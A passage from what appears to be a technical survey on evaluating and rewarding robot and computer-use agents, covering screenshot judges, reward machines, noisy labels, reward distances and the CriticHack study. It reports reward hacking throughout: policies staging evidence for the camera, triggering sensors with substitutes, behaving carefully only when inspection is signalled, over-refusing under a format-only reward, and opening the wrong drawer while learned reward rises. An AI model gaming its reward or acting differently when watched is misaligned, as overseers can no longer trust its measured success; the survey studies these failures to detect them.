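Sometimes the evidence an evaluator needs appears in the recording before the end. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge that checks every screenshot against each requirement of the task and then examines the most relevant screenshots. It approved 1% to 8% of failed attempts, while two earlier judges approved at least 22% and at least 45%. The researchers credit a combination of design changes, not just the extra screenshots. The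 earlier judges also ran on older models, which may explain part of the gap.

*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of missing information. Only 40 of its 321 recorded attempts were at tasks that a judge could typically assess from the visible screen. The rest required checking saved settings or output files. GPT-5.5 judged 78.5% of the attempts correctly from the first and last screenshots, and 86.9% when it could also inspect the machine with software tools. In one case, an agent had updated a spreadsheet correctly but the window had not refreshed, so the judge that saw only screenshots marked the attempt as a failure.

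An accuracy of 78.5% is surprisingly high given how few of the tasks were visible. The likely reason is that appearances and outcomes usually agree, as they do for policy A. Training an agent against the screenshot judge could weaken that agreement and produce a policy more like B.

### More sensors, or the simulator's own state

The most direct remedy is to give the evaluator a sensor that separates the two cases, such as a scale in the drawer. The sensor doesn't have to be very accurate to rank A above B. If it registers a cup in a fraction $t$ of drawers that contain one and a fraction $f$ of drawers that don't, A earns $0.8t$ and B earns $0.5t+0.5f$. With $t=0.9$, A earns more as long as $f$ is below 0.54.

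But a policy can learn to trigger the sensor by other means. If the scale responds to any object of the right weight, a policy that shuts a stone of that weight in the drawer every time earns 0.9, versus 0.72 for A. The scale lets the evaluator distinguish one pair of states that it previously couldn't, but another pair still looks the same to it.

During simulated training, the evaluator can read the true state while the policy receives only images. *OpenComputer* (2026) takes the same approach with software, where the agent works from screenshots. When the agent stops, a program checks the actual state of the machine, and the reward is the fraction of checks that pass. This avoids the problem of missing information as long as the checks cover everything in the instruction.

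A robot's simulator must also include the ways things can go wrong. If it has no gap behind the cabinet, the policy will never learn to avoid losing a cup there. The true state is also no longer available once the policy moves to a physical robot.

### Paying for evidence, or declining to judge

A designer can reward the robot for revealing the result, for instance by moving its arm aside so that the camera can see the cup. This works best if the robot earns the reward for success only when it also shows the evidence. A separate bonus for showing the drawer's contents could go to a robot that displays an empty drawer. Even when the reward is well designed, revealing the result takes time away from the task, which is the problem called overjustification. The robot may also learn to stage the evidence, as OpenAI's robot did by placing its hand between the camera and the object.

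Another option is to let the evaluator abstain. *VeriCUA* by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) does this for computer tasks (another system from October 2026 has the same name). It investigates an agent's claim to have finished and approves the attempt only if it finds independent evidence, such as the contents of a saved file. The table compares it with a judge that uses the same model but only looks at recorded observations. "False approvals" are the share of failed attempts that the system accepted.

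| Test environment | False approvals, simple judge | False approvals, VeriCUA | Cases VeriCUA decided | Accuracy when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA didn't achieve this simply by approving fewer attempts, since it recognized more successes than the simple judge on AndroidWorld, the same share on ScienceBoard and slightly fewer on OSWorld. The last column probably overstates its accuracy, because the cases it left undecided were likely harder.

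Abstaining works well for selecting good examples from a large collection, where doubtful ones can be discarded, but it is harder to use in reinforcement learning. If the evaluator abstains on every closed drawer and the designer counts abstentions as failures, A and B both receive no reward. If the designer drops those attempts from training, only A's visible failures remain. The designer therefore needs another source of evidence about the undecided attempts.

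### Inspecting the result

An inspector can open the drawer after the attempt. In software, this kind of inspection takes more computing power. Shi and colleagues' inspecting judge, running on GPT-5.5, used a median of about 15,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and a mean of nearly 60,000, compared with about 3,000 for screenshots alone. The judge's rewards seem good enough for training, since agents trained on them completed 34.0% of test tasks, compared with 34.9% for agents trained with exact checking scripts.

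An inspector also has to choose what to check and when to stop. If an agent was supposed to add notes to every slide, finding one slide without notes is enough to show that it failed. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, the other system of that name, trained a small model to make these choices. The training reward was highest for a correct verdict without an inspection, and the penalty for a wrong verdict was larger if the model hadn't inspected anything. Across three sets of tasks, the model's verdicts matched the true outcome 74.1% of the time on average, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 prompted with examples, and its inspections used roughly half as many tokens.

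Inspection can change what it measures. Wang and colleagues allowed only one inspection of each final state in training, partly because the inspector's clicks could alter the state. Similarly, opening a drawer to inspect it can tip over a cup.

If inspections are expensive, a designer can inspect a random sample of attempts, similar to how Lang and colleagues suggest mixing costly full observations with cheap partial ones. Suppose a person opens the drawer after a random 10% of attempts and gives a reward of 10 for each success found, while all other attempts receive no reward. The average reward is then correct, at 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B.

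Sampling makes the reward noisier. For B, the variance of the reward rises from 0.25 to 4.75, so estimating its success rate to the same precision takes 19 times as many attempts and about twice as many inspections. The robot must also be unable to predict which attempts will be inspected. If a person's presence signals an inspection, the policy can learn to place the cup carefully only when someone is there.

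## How can a reward keep track of what has already happened?

Some instructions depend on the order of events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. A reward based only on the agent's current position would be the same for an agent that completed this task and one that walked straight to the office, because both end up on the same square.

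Any evaluator of the cup instruction must keep a record of earlier pushes, because the force limit covers the whole attempt. An evaluator that relies on a camera must also record where the cup went.

### A small machine as memory

A reward machine can provide this memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, and in the version that Parac and colleagues use, a machine has these parts:

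- $U$ is a finite set of machine states.
- $\mathcal P$ is a set of propositions. The *label* at each step is the set of propositions that hold.
- $\delta_u(u,L)$ is the machine state that follows $u$ when the label is $L$.
- $\delta_r(u,u')$ is the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$.
- $u_0$ is the initial state, $u_A$ is the accepting state, which means success, and $u_R$ is the rejecting state, which means permanent failure.

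A machine for the cup task could use four propositions: the cup is visible in the open drawer, the cup is visible outside the drawer, the drawer is closed, and the force is above 20 newtons. It starts in the state "Outside". The force rule takes priority over the others. If no rule applies, the machine stays in its current state and the reward is zero.

| Current state | Label | Next state | Reward |
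|---|---|---|---|
| Outside or Inside | Force above 20 newtons | Failed | −1 |
| Outside | Cup visible in the open drawer | Inside | 0.3 |
| Inside | Cup visible outside the drawer | Outside | −0.3 |
| Inside | Drawer closed, cup not visible outside | Finished | 1 |

Closing an empty drawer earns nothing because the machine is still in "Outside". A robot also can't collect the final reward after pushing too hard, whereas the weighted penalty in the reward code allowed this. But the robot may still risk pushing too hard. If the cup is already inside and an attempt to close the drawer has probability $p$ of breaking the limit, the attempt earns $1-2p$ on average, so training favours trying whenever $p$ is below one half.

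Without the −0.3, a robot could earn 0.3 repeatedly by taking the cup out and putting it back. Transitions that undo progress are easy to forget. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote reward machines for several tasks. In a grid world where the agent needed a key, GPT-4o left out the transition for dropping the key, and a person had to ask the model to add it.

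The policy receives the machine's state as well as its own observations, so at an open drawer it can learn to push the drawer shut if the cup is inside and to fetch the cup if it isn't. Standard learning algorithms can use this reward because it depends only on the current state of the world and the machine.

Designers can also write such tasks in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. Let $c$ mean that the cup is visible in the open drawer, $d$ that the drawer is closed and $f$ that the force is above the limit. Then the instruction is roughly

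$$\Diamond(c\wedge\Diamond d)\wedge\Box\neg f,$$

where $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later time" and $\Box$ means "now and at all later times". The formula requires the cup to appear in the drawer, the drawer to close after that, and the force never to exceed the limit. It would also accept an attempt in which the robot took the cup out again before closing the drawer, so it needs another clause. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, note that reward machines can express any task written in this logic for attempts of finite length. Signal temporal logic, a related language, works with measured quantities such as force instead of propositions.

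The machine's record of what has happened is only as accurate as the labels it receives. If the cup tips over the back of the drawer and the camera doesn't see it, the machine receives no label showing that the cup is outside. It stays in "Inside" and gives the full reward when the drawer closes.

### How label errors build up

Suppose the cup is on the table, and the labelling function wrongly reports it in the drawer in 2% of frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false transition in 50 steps is

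$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64.$$

A robot that checks its camera ten times a second takes 50 steps in five seconds. To bring the chance of at least one error in those steps down to 5%, the error rate per frame would have to be about 0.1%.

The damage from a false report depends on whether the machine can recover. After a false report that the cup is in the drawer, a correct report that it is on the table returns the machine to "Outside". The machine cannot leave "Failed" or "Finished", so a single false force reading can ruin a good attempt.

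Parac and Ardon measured the effect by adding errors to correct labels in GeoGrid, where an agent had to visit six objects in a required order of colours. When they flipped each proposition with 2% probability at every step, a machine that accepted every label ended up in a wrong state in 46% of episodes. Agents trained with this machine succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 98% when the labels were correct. At a flip rate of 5%, their success rate fell to 16%.

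### A belief over machine states

Instead of accepting every label, the evaluator can keep a belief over the machine's states. Let $\tilde u_t[u]$ be the probability that the machine should be in state $u$ at step $t$. After receiving a possibly wrong label $\tilde L$, Parac and Ardon update it by

$$\tilde u_{t}[u']\propto\sum_u \tilde u_{t-1}[u]\sum_{L}P(L\mid u)\,\mathbf 1[\delta_u(u,L)=u']\,P(\tilde L\mid L).$$

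The sum runs over every possible true label $L$. $P(L\mid u)$ is the probability of that label in machine state $u$, and $P(\tilde L\mid L)$ is the probability that the labelling function outputs $\tilde L$ when the true label is $L$. The factor $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if $L$ would move the machine from $u$ to $u'$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in the cup task the machine is certainly in "Outside", and the cup has a 1% chance of entering the drawer at any step. Suppose also that the labelling function reports a cup in the drawer 90% of the time when there is one and 2% of the time when there isn't. It now reports one. The weight for "Inside" is $0.01\times0.9=0.009$ and the weight for "Outside" is $0.99\times0.02=0.0198$. Dividing each by their total gives "Inside" a probability of 31%, so a single report isn't enough to conclude that the cup is in the drawer.

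If the next frame produces the same report, the probability rises to 95%, provided that a cup in the drawer stays there and errors in successive frames are independent. But if a reflection on the drawer causes the same error in both frames, the second report adds no information, and the probability should stay near 31%.

### Why repeated labels can mislead

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this problem and introduced a general framework for reward machines with unreliable labels. In its main example, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks similar. It knows only the probability that each square contains gold.

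If the robot digs at a square with a 30% chance of gold, it should believe with 30% probability that it has some. Digging there again shouldn't change this, since the square either contains gold or doesn't. A method that treats each dig as an independent chance instead arrives at 51% after two digs and, in general, at

$$1-0.7^{k}$$

after $k$ digs. Ten digs give a probability of 97%, although the true chance is still 30%.

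Better estimates for individual steps can't solve this, because the 30% estimate is already correct for every dig. It would also be correct if each dig were independent of the others, and the right answer after two digs would then be 51%. The method receives the same numbers in both situations, so it can't be right in both.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the machine's state. The naive method accepts the most likely label at each step. Independent belief updating keeps probabilities but treats successive labels as unrelated. Temporal dependency modelling trains a network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn which observations repeat the same evidence.

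Agents using the simpler methods learned some strange behaviour. With the naive method, a simulated car often reversed through a red light because its forward-facing camera couldn't see the light while reversing. With independent updating, a cleaning robot often waited in the hallway without entering the kitchen. At every step, the method counted again the small chance that each chore was already done, until the chores seemed finished. Agents using temporal dependency modelling did nearly as well as agents with perfect labels.

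These agents received the true reward during training, so their mistakes came from tracking the task badly. The consequences could be worse with a language-specified reward, because the evaluator would compute the reward from the same faulty belief. The cleaning robot would then earn reward for waiting in the hallway.

Temporal dependency modelling requires labelled training data. The researchers trained its networks on 2,000 episodes per environment, all labelled with the correct machine state. Each new machine requires a new network, and transitions that are rare in the data, which may include dangerous ones, are hard to learn.

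Parac and colleagues address the case where nobody has written the reward machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, infers one from noisy labels and from whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither. Agents trained with it did about as well as agents with handwritten machines. The method is less useful when a sentence already describes the task, and a physical robot may have no way to detect whether an episode succeeded.

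### Where the labels come from

In *ARM-FM*, GPT-4o wrote a short Python function for each proposition. For example, the function for "has key" checks whether the object the agent is carrying is a key. A second copy of the model criticized the machine and the functions over several rounds, and a person could intervene.

With these machines, agents solved long MiniGrid tasks on which every baseline failed and learned to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world. One baseline, which used CLIP to compare each image with a description of the goal, made no progress in MiniGrid. But the labelling functions read the simulator's variables directly, so they have the same limitation as reward code on a physical robot. Some are also specific to one layout. For example, the function for entering the goal room checks only whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns.

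Choosing the reward values was also difficult. On simulated manipulation tasks, the values GPT-4o chose led the arm to grasp an object but not move it to the target. A person rescaled the values without changing the reward machine's transitions. A reward machine can therefore represent a task correctly and still give poor incentives.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* replaces the Python functions with a neural network that learns the propositions from labelled attempts. The researchers operated a simulated robot arm to record 350 attempts involving two drawers and three boxes. In GeoGrid, they used 5,000 attempts by an agent that moved at random. A handwritten program labelled all of the attempts, though people could in principle label camera recordings.

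Learning propositions separately lets a designer combine them into new tasks. None of the 350 attempts involved more than one box, yet the trained arm picked up all three in the required order every time. It succeeded 61% of the time on a task that required lifting a green box, first opening a drawer if the box was hidden inside. The researchers also used the same data to train a network to predict the reward for each whole task. On the drawer tasks, policies trained on those predictions earned a high predicted reward but a low true reward, a case of reward hacking.

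The robot arm rarely opened a drawer by random movement, so the reward machine almost never changed state. Agents trained only on the machine's rewards for these changes scored zero on all three drawer tasks. The researchers therefore added to the reward a learned estimate of how close the robot was to making each proposition true.

### Labels from a vision-language model

RM-VLM, the system by Parac and Ardon from November 2026, gets its labels from a general-purpose vision-language model. It works in five steps:

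1. A language model reads all the task descriptions for an environment and writes a shared list of propositions.
2. It writes a small reward machine for each independent part of a task, and software combines them.
3. A vision-language model looks at recorded images and answers a question about each proposition, such as "Is the drawer open?"
4. The system trains a small, fast classifier on these answers.
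5. A learning algorithm trains a policy on the recordings, using the belief over machine states to compute the reward.

The same open model, Gemma-4-31B, did both the writing and the labelling.

The reward at each step is the change in how much the machine has probably paid so far:

$$r_t=\sum_u\tilde u_t[u]\,\alpha_t[u]-\sum_u\tilde u_{t-1}[u]\,\alpha_{t-1}[u].$$

Here $\alpha_t[u]$ is the expected total reward up to step $t$ if the machine is now in state $u$. In the cup example, "Inside" is worth 0.3. The first report of a cup in the drawer raises the probability of "Inside" to 31%, so the robot earns about 0.09. The second report earns it about 0.19 more. If later frames show the cup on the table, the probability falls and the robot loses this reward.

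The belief also depends on knowledge about what can happen. In GeoGrid, every object has a colour and a shape, so if the labelling function reports a red object but no shape, the report is probably wrong. In one worked example, the belief then gives a 94% chance that the agent hasn't reached a red object. If the function reports both red and a circle, the belief gives an 84% chance that the agent has reached one.

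The researchers tested RM-VLM on four tasks in each of three simulated settings. They compared it with baselines that imitated the recorded behaviour, used Generative Value Learning to estimate progress, or asked the vision-language model whether the whole task was complete. The table gives the range of success rates across each set of tasks.

| Setting | RM-VLM | Best baseline for each task |
|---|---|---|
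| GeoGrid, a simple grid | 95–100% | 0–34% |
| OGBench-Scene, a robot arm | 53–98% | 2–73% |
| MiniWorld-Pickup, a 3D room seen in first person | 56–93% | 18–44% |

RM-VLM beat every baseline on all 12 tasks. Adding progress estimates from Generative Value Learning made little difference to the final results. The comparison favours RM-VLM somewhat, because it received expert-written machines and measured error rates that the baselines lacked.

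The robot-arm results help separate labelling errors from other difficulties. The next table compares ways of tracking the machine, and its last column gives the results with correct labels.

| Task | Labels accepted as true | Independent updating | RM-VLM's belief | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
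| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

Even with correct labels, only 72% of attempts at the last task succeeded, so the remaining failures probably came from controlling the arm. Control probably also explains most failures on a MiniWorld task that prohibited picking up boxes, where RM-VLM succeeded on 56% of attempts and correct labels raised this only to 58%.

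Closing and locking is the exception, because it depends on recognizing a closed drawer and a closed window. The vision-language model was right about the drawer in 74.6% of frames and about the window in 59.0%. The window was fully open in 36.1% of frames, so always answering that it was not fully open would have been right more often. The belief still worked well for opening the drawer and window, probably because both had to be unlocked first and the model identified locks correctly at least 97% of the time.

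A different learning algorithm, Flow Q-Learning, reached 92% on the closing task with the same labels, but it did worse than the original algorithm on the two cube tasks, at 61% and 47%. The low score of 53% therefore reflects how labelling errors interacted with one algorithm, and doesn't mean the labels were useless.

The model's 99.3% accuracy about whether the cube was in the drawer may not carry over to the cup task, because its prompt contained the rule "If the cube is not visible, it is inside the drawer." This assumption was safe in the simulation, but in a kitchen it would count a cup behind the cabinet as a success. The images also showed the robot's arm as transparent, so it never blocked the view.

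### What RM-VLM still needs from people

The language model's machines were nearly always equivalent to the experts', as the first section reported, and all 120 were equivalent when the model received the experts' propositions. However, the policies trained on machines, propositions and prior probabilities that experts had written, so no experiment tested the whole process from sentence to policy. For commands this short, the generated machines would probably have done almost as well as the experts'.

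The belief update also needs the true-positive and false-positive rates for every proposition, which the researchers measured on labelled attempts. Rough estimates can be enough. In GeoGrid with 2% of labels flipped, assuming half or twice the true error rate changed the success rate by at most two percentage points. But with 5% flipped, assuming twice the true error rate reduced success from 52% to zero, because the belief became too uncertain to learn from. A designer who moves the camera should therefore measure the rates again.

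Correlated errors also remain a concern, because the update assumes that the errors in successive images are independent once the true labels are known. In the robot-arm recordings, the vision-language model labelled every tenth frame and software filled in the rest, so one mistake could affect several frames. The update accounts for what can happen, which limits the damage, but it still assumes independence.

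Finally, the researchers saved several versions of each policy, tested them in the simulator and kept the best. This requires a reliable way to check for success, which a physical robot may not have.

### Reward models with their own memory

A visual reward model can instead learn what to remember. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a model, REMORA, and a dataset to test it, ReSTEP. The dataset contains 3,156 recordings (about 15.7 hours) of one type of robot turning over parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the frames that show errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

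REMORA keeps eight memory slots for each camera, each of which holds a list of numbers. For every new frame, it computes candidate contents $C_t$ and blends them with the old memory $M_{t-1}$:

$$M_t=\operatorname{LN}\big((1-G_t)\odot M_{t-1}+G_t\odot C_t\big).$$

The learned values in $G_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of each number in the memory to replace. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\operatorname{LN}$ rescales the result. The memory stays the same size however long the attempt lasts.

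The model then gives probabilities for 201 levels of progress instead of a single estimate. If an image fits 20% and 80% completion equally well, the average of 50% matches neither stage. REMORA instead selects the peak in the probabilities that is closest to its previous estimate.

The next table compares REMORA with SARM, an earlier progress model. Error is the average distance from the target in percentage points. Order is a rank correlation with the target, where 1 is perfect.

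| Model | Parcels: error | Parcels: order | Bottles: error | Bottles: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 | 3.31 | 0.959 |
| REMORA, using the median instead of a peak | 1.09 | 0.999 | 6.04 | 0.870 |
| SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 | 3.47 | 0.978 |

Selecting a peak helped a great deal with bottles, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes. For bottles, REMORA had a slightly lower error than SARM, but SARM ordered the moments of an attempt better.

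The evidence for the memory itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues replaced it with four frames chosen from the recent past, and the error on parcels was 1.49 when the frames covered a tenth of a second and 1.14 when they covered three seconds. REMORA's 1.10 is only a little better. They made this comparison only on parcels, where only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake, so it provides almost no evidence about remembering mistakes.

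The targets are also partly artificial. During a marked error, the target usually falls as fast as it had been rising, even though a robot can undo a minute of work by dropping a bottle. Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would mistake a lost object for a stored one. The researchers haven't yet trained a policy on REMORA's estimates.

A learned memory can retain details that nobody named as propositions, such as a cup wobbling at the back of the drawer. But it is harder for a person to inspect than a machine with four named states, and neither can recover an event that the camera missed. Temporal dependency modelling combines some advantages of both, because its network can use the whole history but still outputs a probability for each named state. For the cup task, its training data would need labelled attempts in which the cup falls behind the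 drawer and others in which it stays inside.

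## How can a reward be tested before it is trusted?

Designers can compare a reward's scores with labels on recorded rollouts, measure its distance from a reward they already trust, or train a policy on it and measure the true outcome separately. These tests catch different faults, and a reward can pass some of them and still train the wrong behaviour.

### Scoring labelled rollouts

In the simplest test, a person labels recorded attempts as successes or failures, and the designer compares the labels with the evaluator's verdicts. False positives, which reward failures, are worth counting separately from false negatives, which withhold reward from successes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) added both kinds of error to a correct reward. Learning got sharply worse as false positives became more common, but false negatives did much less harm, since an agent can still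 learn from the successes that do earn a reward.

A stricter threshold can reduce false positives but increase false negatives. *VLAW* (2026) used a small vision-language model to judge robot videos and found its yes-or-no answers too optimistic. It therefore accepted an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives on 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand.

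Forty attempts may be enough to expose a bad evaluator, but they are too few to establish that one is good. If 20 of them are failures and the evaluator rejects all 20, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the evaluator would have to reject about 300 failures without a mistake.

A summary statistic can also hide the errors that matter. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) examined evaluators for choosing between finished policies. In one example, two evaluators each have a correlation of about 0.954 with the real success rates of three policies on three tasks. Choosing the top-scoring policy for each task gives a success rate 6.7 percentage points below the best choices with one evaluator and 20 points below with the other. Viola also collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation. None was high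 enough to guarantee a loss of at most five points, and even the highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points. These bounds describe the worst case, so the usual loss may be much smaller.

### Why low error can still allow high regret

*Regret* is the true return that a designer loses by using one policy instead of the best one:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)=J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi).$$

Here $J$ is the true average return, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the policy trained on the learned reward. Researchers often divide regret by the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

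*CriticHack* cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain why. A test set shows only that a reward is accurate on the kind of data in the set, and optimizing the reward changes the data it is applied to.

A made-up set of recordings of the cup task shows how large the gap can be.

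| Outcome | Share of recordings | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the closed drawer | 40% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Cup left in plain view | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| Cup behind the cabinet, drawer closed | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The average error is low, at $0.4\times0.05+0.01\times1=0.03$, but the policy with the highest predicted reward loses the cup behind the cabinet every time. If a perfect policy was possible, the regret of the policy that loses the cup is 1, the maximum. Collecting more recordings from the same policy that produced the original ones would hardly change the measured error, because the cup would still be lost in about 1% of them.

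Accuracy doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn quickly, either. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A model can rank every pair correctly yet give nearly the same score to all the policy's current outputs, which gives the learning algorithm only a weak signal. The paper proves that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward across the starting policy's outputs. If $V$ falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold.

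The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so a reward model that trains one policy well may train another badly. Razin and colleagues confirmed the pattern in language models with up to 8 billion parameters, not in robots. Accuracy is still worth measuring, because Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models tended to train better policies, but it is not a sufficient test on its own.

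### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who already has a trusted reward, such as a program that reads a simulator's state, can compare a new reward with it directly. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other doesn't work well, because rewards with different values can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which adds

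$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The function $\Phi$ gives each state a number, which in the cup task might rise as the cup gets closer to the drawer. As with payments for changes in progress, the intermediate additions cancel, which over a long attempt leaves only a term that depends on where the attempt began.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any shaping by computing

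$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. If shaping raised the reward for arriving at $s'$, it also lowered the average reward for leaving $s'$, and adding the two cancels the change. EPIC then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

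$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, which takes care of the doubling.

A small EPIC distance limits regret. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $J_A$ is the return under $R_A$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A)-J_A(\pi_B)\le\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

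Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the reward, and $K$ depends on how well the test data cover the transitions the two policies make. If a policy often makes a transition that is rare in the test data, $K$ is large and the bound is weak. If that transition is missing from the data, there is no bound. A test set without lost cups therefore causes the same problem here as it does for prediction error.

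The bound can be loose even with perfect coverage. Suppose $K=1$, every reward is 1 or −1, and $\gamma=0.99$. Regret then can't exceed 200, but the bound is 1,600 times the distance. So the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/8, which requires a correlation above about 0.97.

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which take account of how the environment behaves:

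$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right).$$

The function $c$ removes shaping, along with any differences that average out over the environment's random outcomes. Dividing by the size $n$ removes scale, and $m$ measures the distance that remains. The result is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. STARC also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret as a fraction of the possible range. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret, and a large one guarantees that choosing between policies by the wrong reward can lead to high regret. The researchers prove that EPIC gives no such guarantee relative to that range.

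Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the distance between two rewards had a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a simulated reaching task with continuous states, an estimate of STARC from samples put four altered rewards in the expected order. However, it gave a distance of about 0.90 for a reward equivalent to the original, when the correct distance was zero. Estimates like this can help a designer compare candidate rewards but are a poor basis for a fixed pass mark.

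Reward distances suit reward code best, because a program can compute a reward for any state a designer gives it. A designer without a trusted reward could have a language model write several programs from the same sentence and measure the distances between them. A large distance would suggest that the sentence is ambiguous. Gleave and colleagues suggest something similar for learned rewards, reasoning that a result is more likely to be correct if several methods reach it. However, programs from one language model may share a mistake, such as a missing force term.

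Visual reward models are harder to compare this way because they need an image of every state. EPIC also combines states at random, which can produce transitions that never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on such transitions because they lie outside its training data. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how two rewards rank whole attempts, doesn't need invented transitions, but its result depends on which attempts the designer includes.

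### Training a policy and checking the result

The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward and measure its behavior without using that reward. This takes a lot of time and compute, and a bad result could be due to either the reward or the learning algorithm. If a true reward is available, training a second policy on it with the same algorithm helps show which is the cause.

An agent can also behave well in a test when its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states, in which the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent goes to A and seems to have learned the right preferences, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C. In the cup task, A could be the cup in the drawer, B the cup left on the table and C the cup on the floor. A robot with the wrong ranking would put the cup in the drawer, but if the drawer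 jammed, it would put the cup on the floor instead of leaving it on the table.

Measurements during training can show whether higher rewards come from better behaviour. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One of their rewards scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. As the smallest model trained on this reward, its score rose, but a separate, much larger model rated its answers as getting worse. The larger model classified 42.6% of the outputs as reward hacking.

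To check whether training had created these failures, they compared each new output with the output for the same input before reinforcement learning. They define the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate as

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big(\text{hacking}\mid r(y_{\text{new}})>r(y_{\text{old}})\big),$$

where $r(y)$ is the training reward for output $y$. If this rate is higher than the share of hacking among all new outputs, the gains in reward are concentrated on failures. A robotics team could run the old and new policies from the same starting positions and make the same comparison, as long as something other than the reward decides which attempts failed.

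### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (October 2026) shows that a policy can increasingly act on the wrong object even while the visual reward model separates successes from failures and the success rate rises during training. Designers often trust a visual reward model on the basis of these two signs.

A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. If an attempt didn't succeed and the robot opened the upper drawer by more than another 20 millimetres, it counted as a wrong-object failure. The researchers took these measurements from the simulator, independently of the reward model.

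They started with a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further on one reward at a time, using 5,040 attempts per run. For comparison, they also trained the initial policy on the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer's opening. In 512 test attempts, the initial policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

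| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate improved in every row, so it would not have revealed the extra wrong-object failures on its own. Because the runs shared the same starting policy, task and learning algorithm, those failures must have come from the learned rewards.

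Robometer's overall accuracy gave no warning either. On the initial policy's attempts, a random success scored higher than a random failure with a probability of 0.850. Against a random wrong-object failure, the probability was only 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The poor figure disappeared into the good one because only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer:

$$0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914\approx0.850.$$

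The 0.914 is the corresponding figure for all other failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognize.

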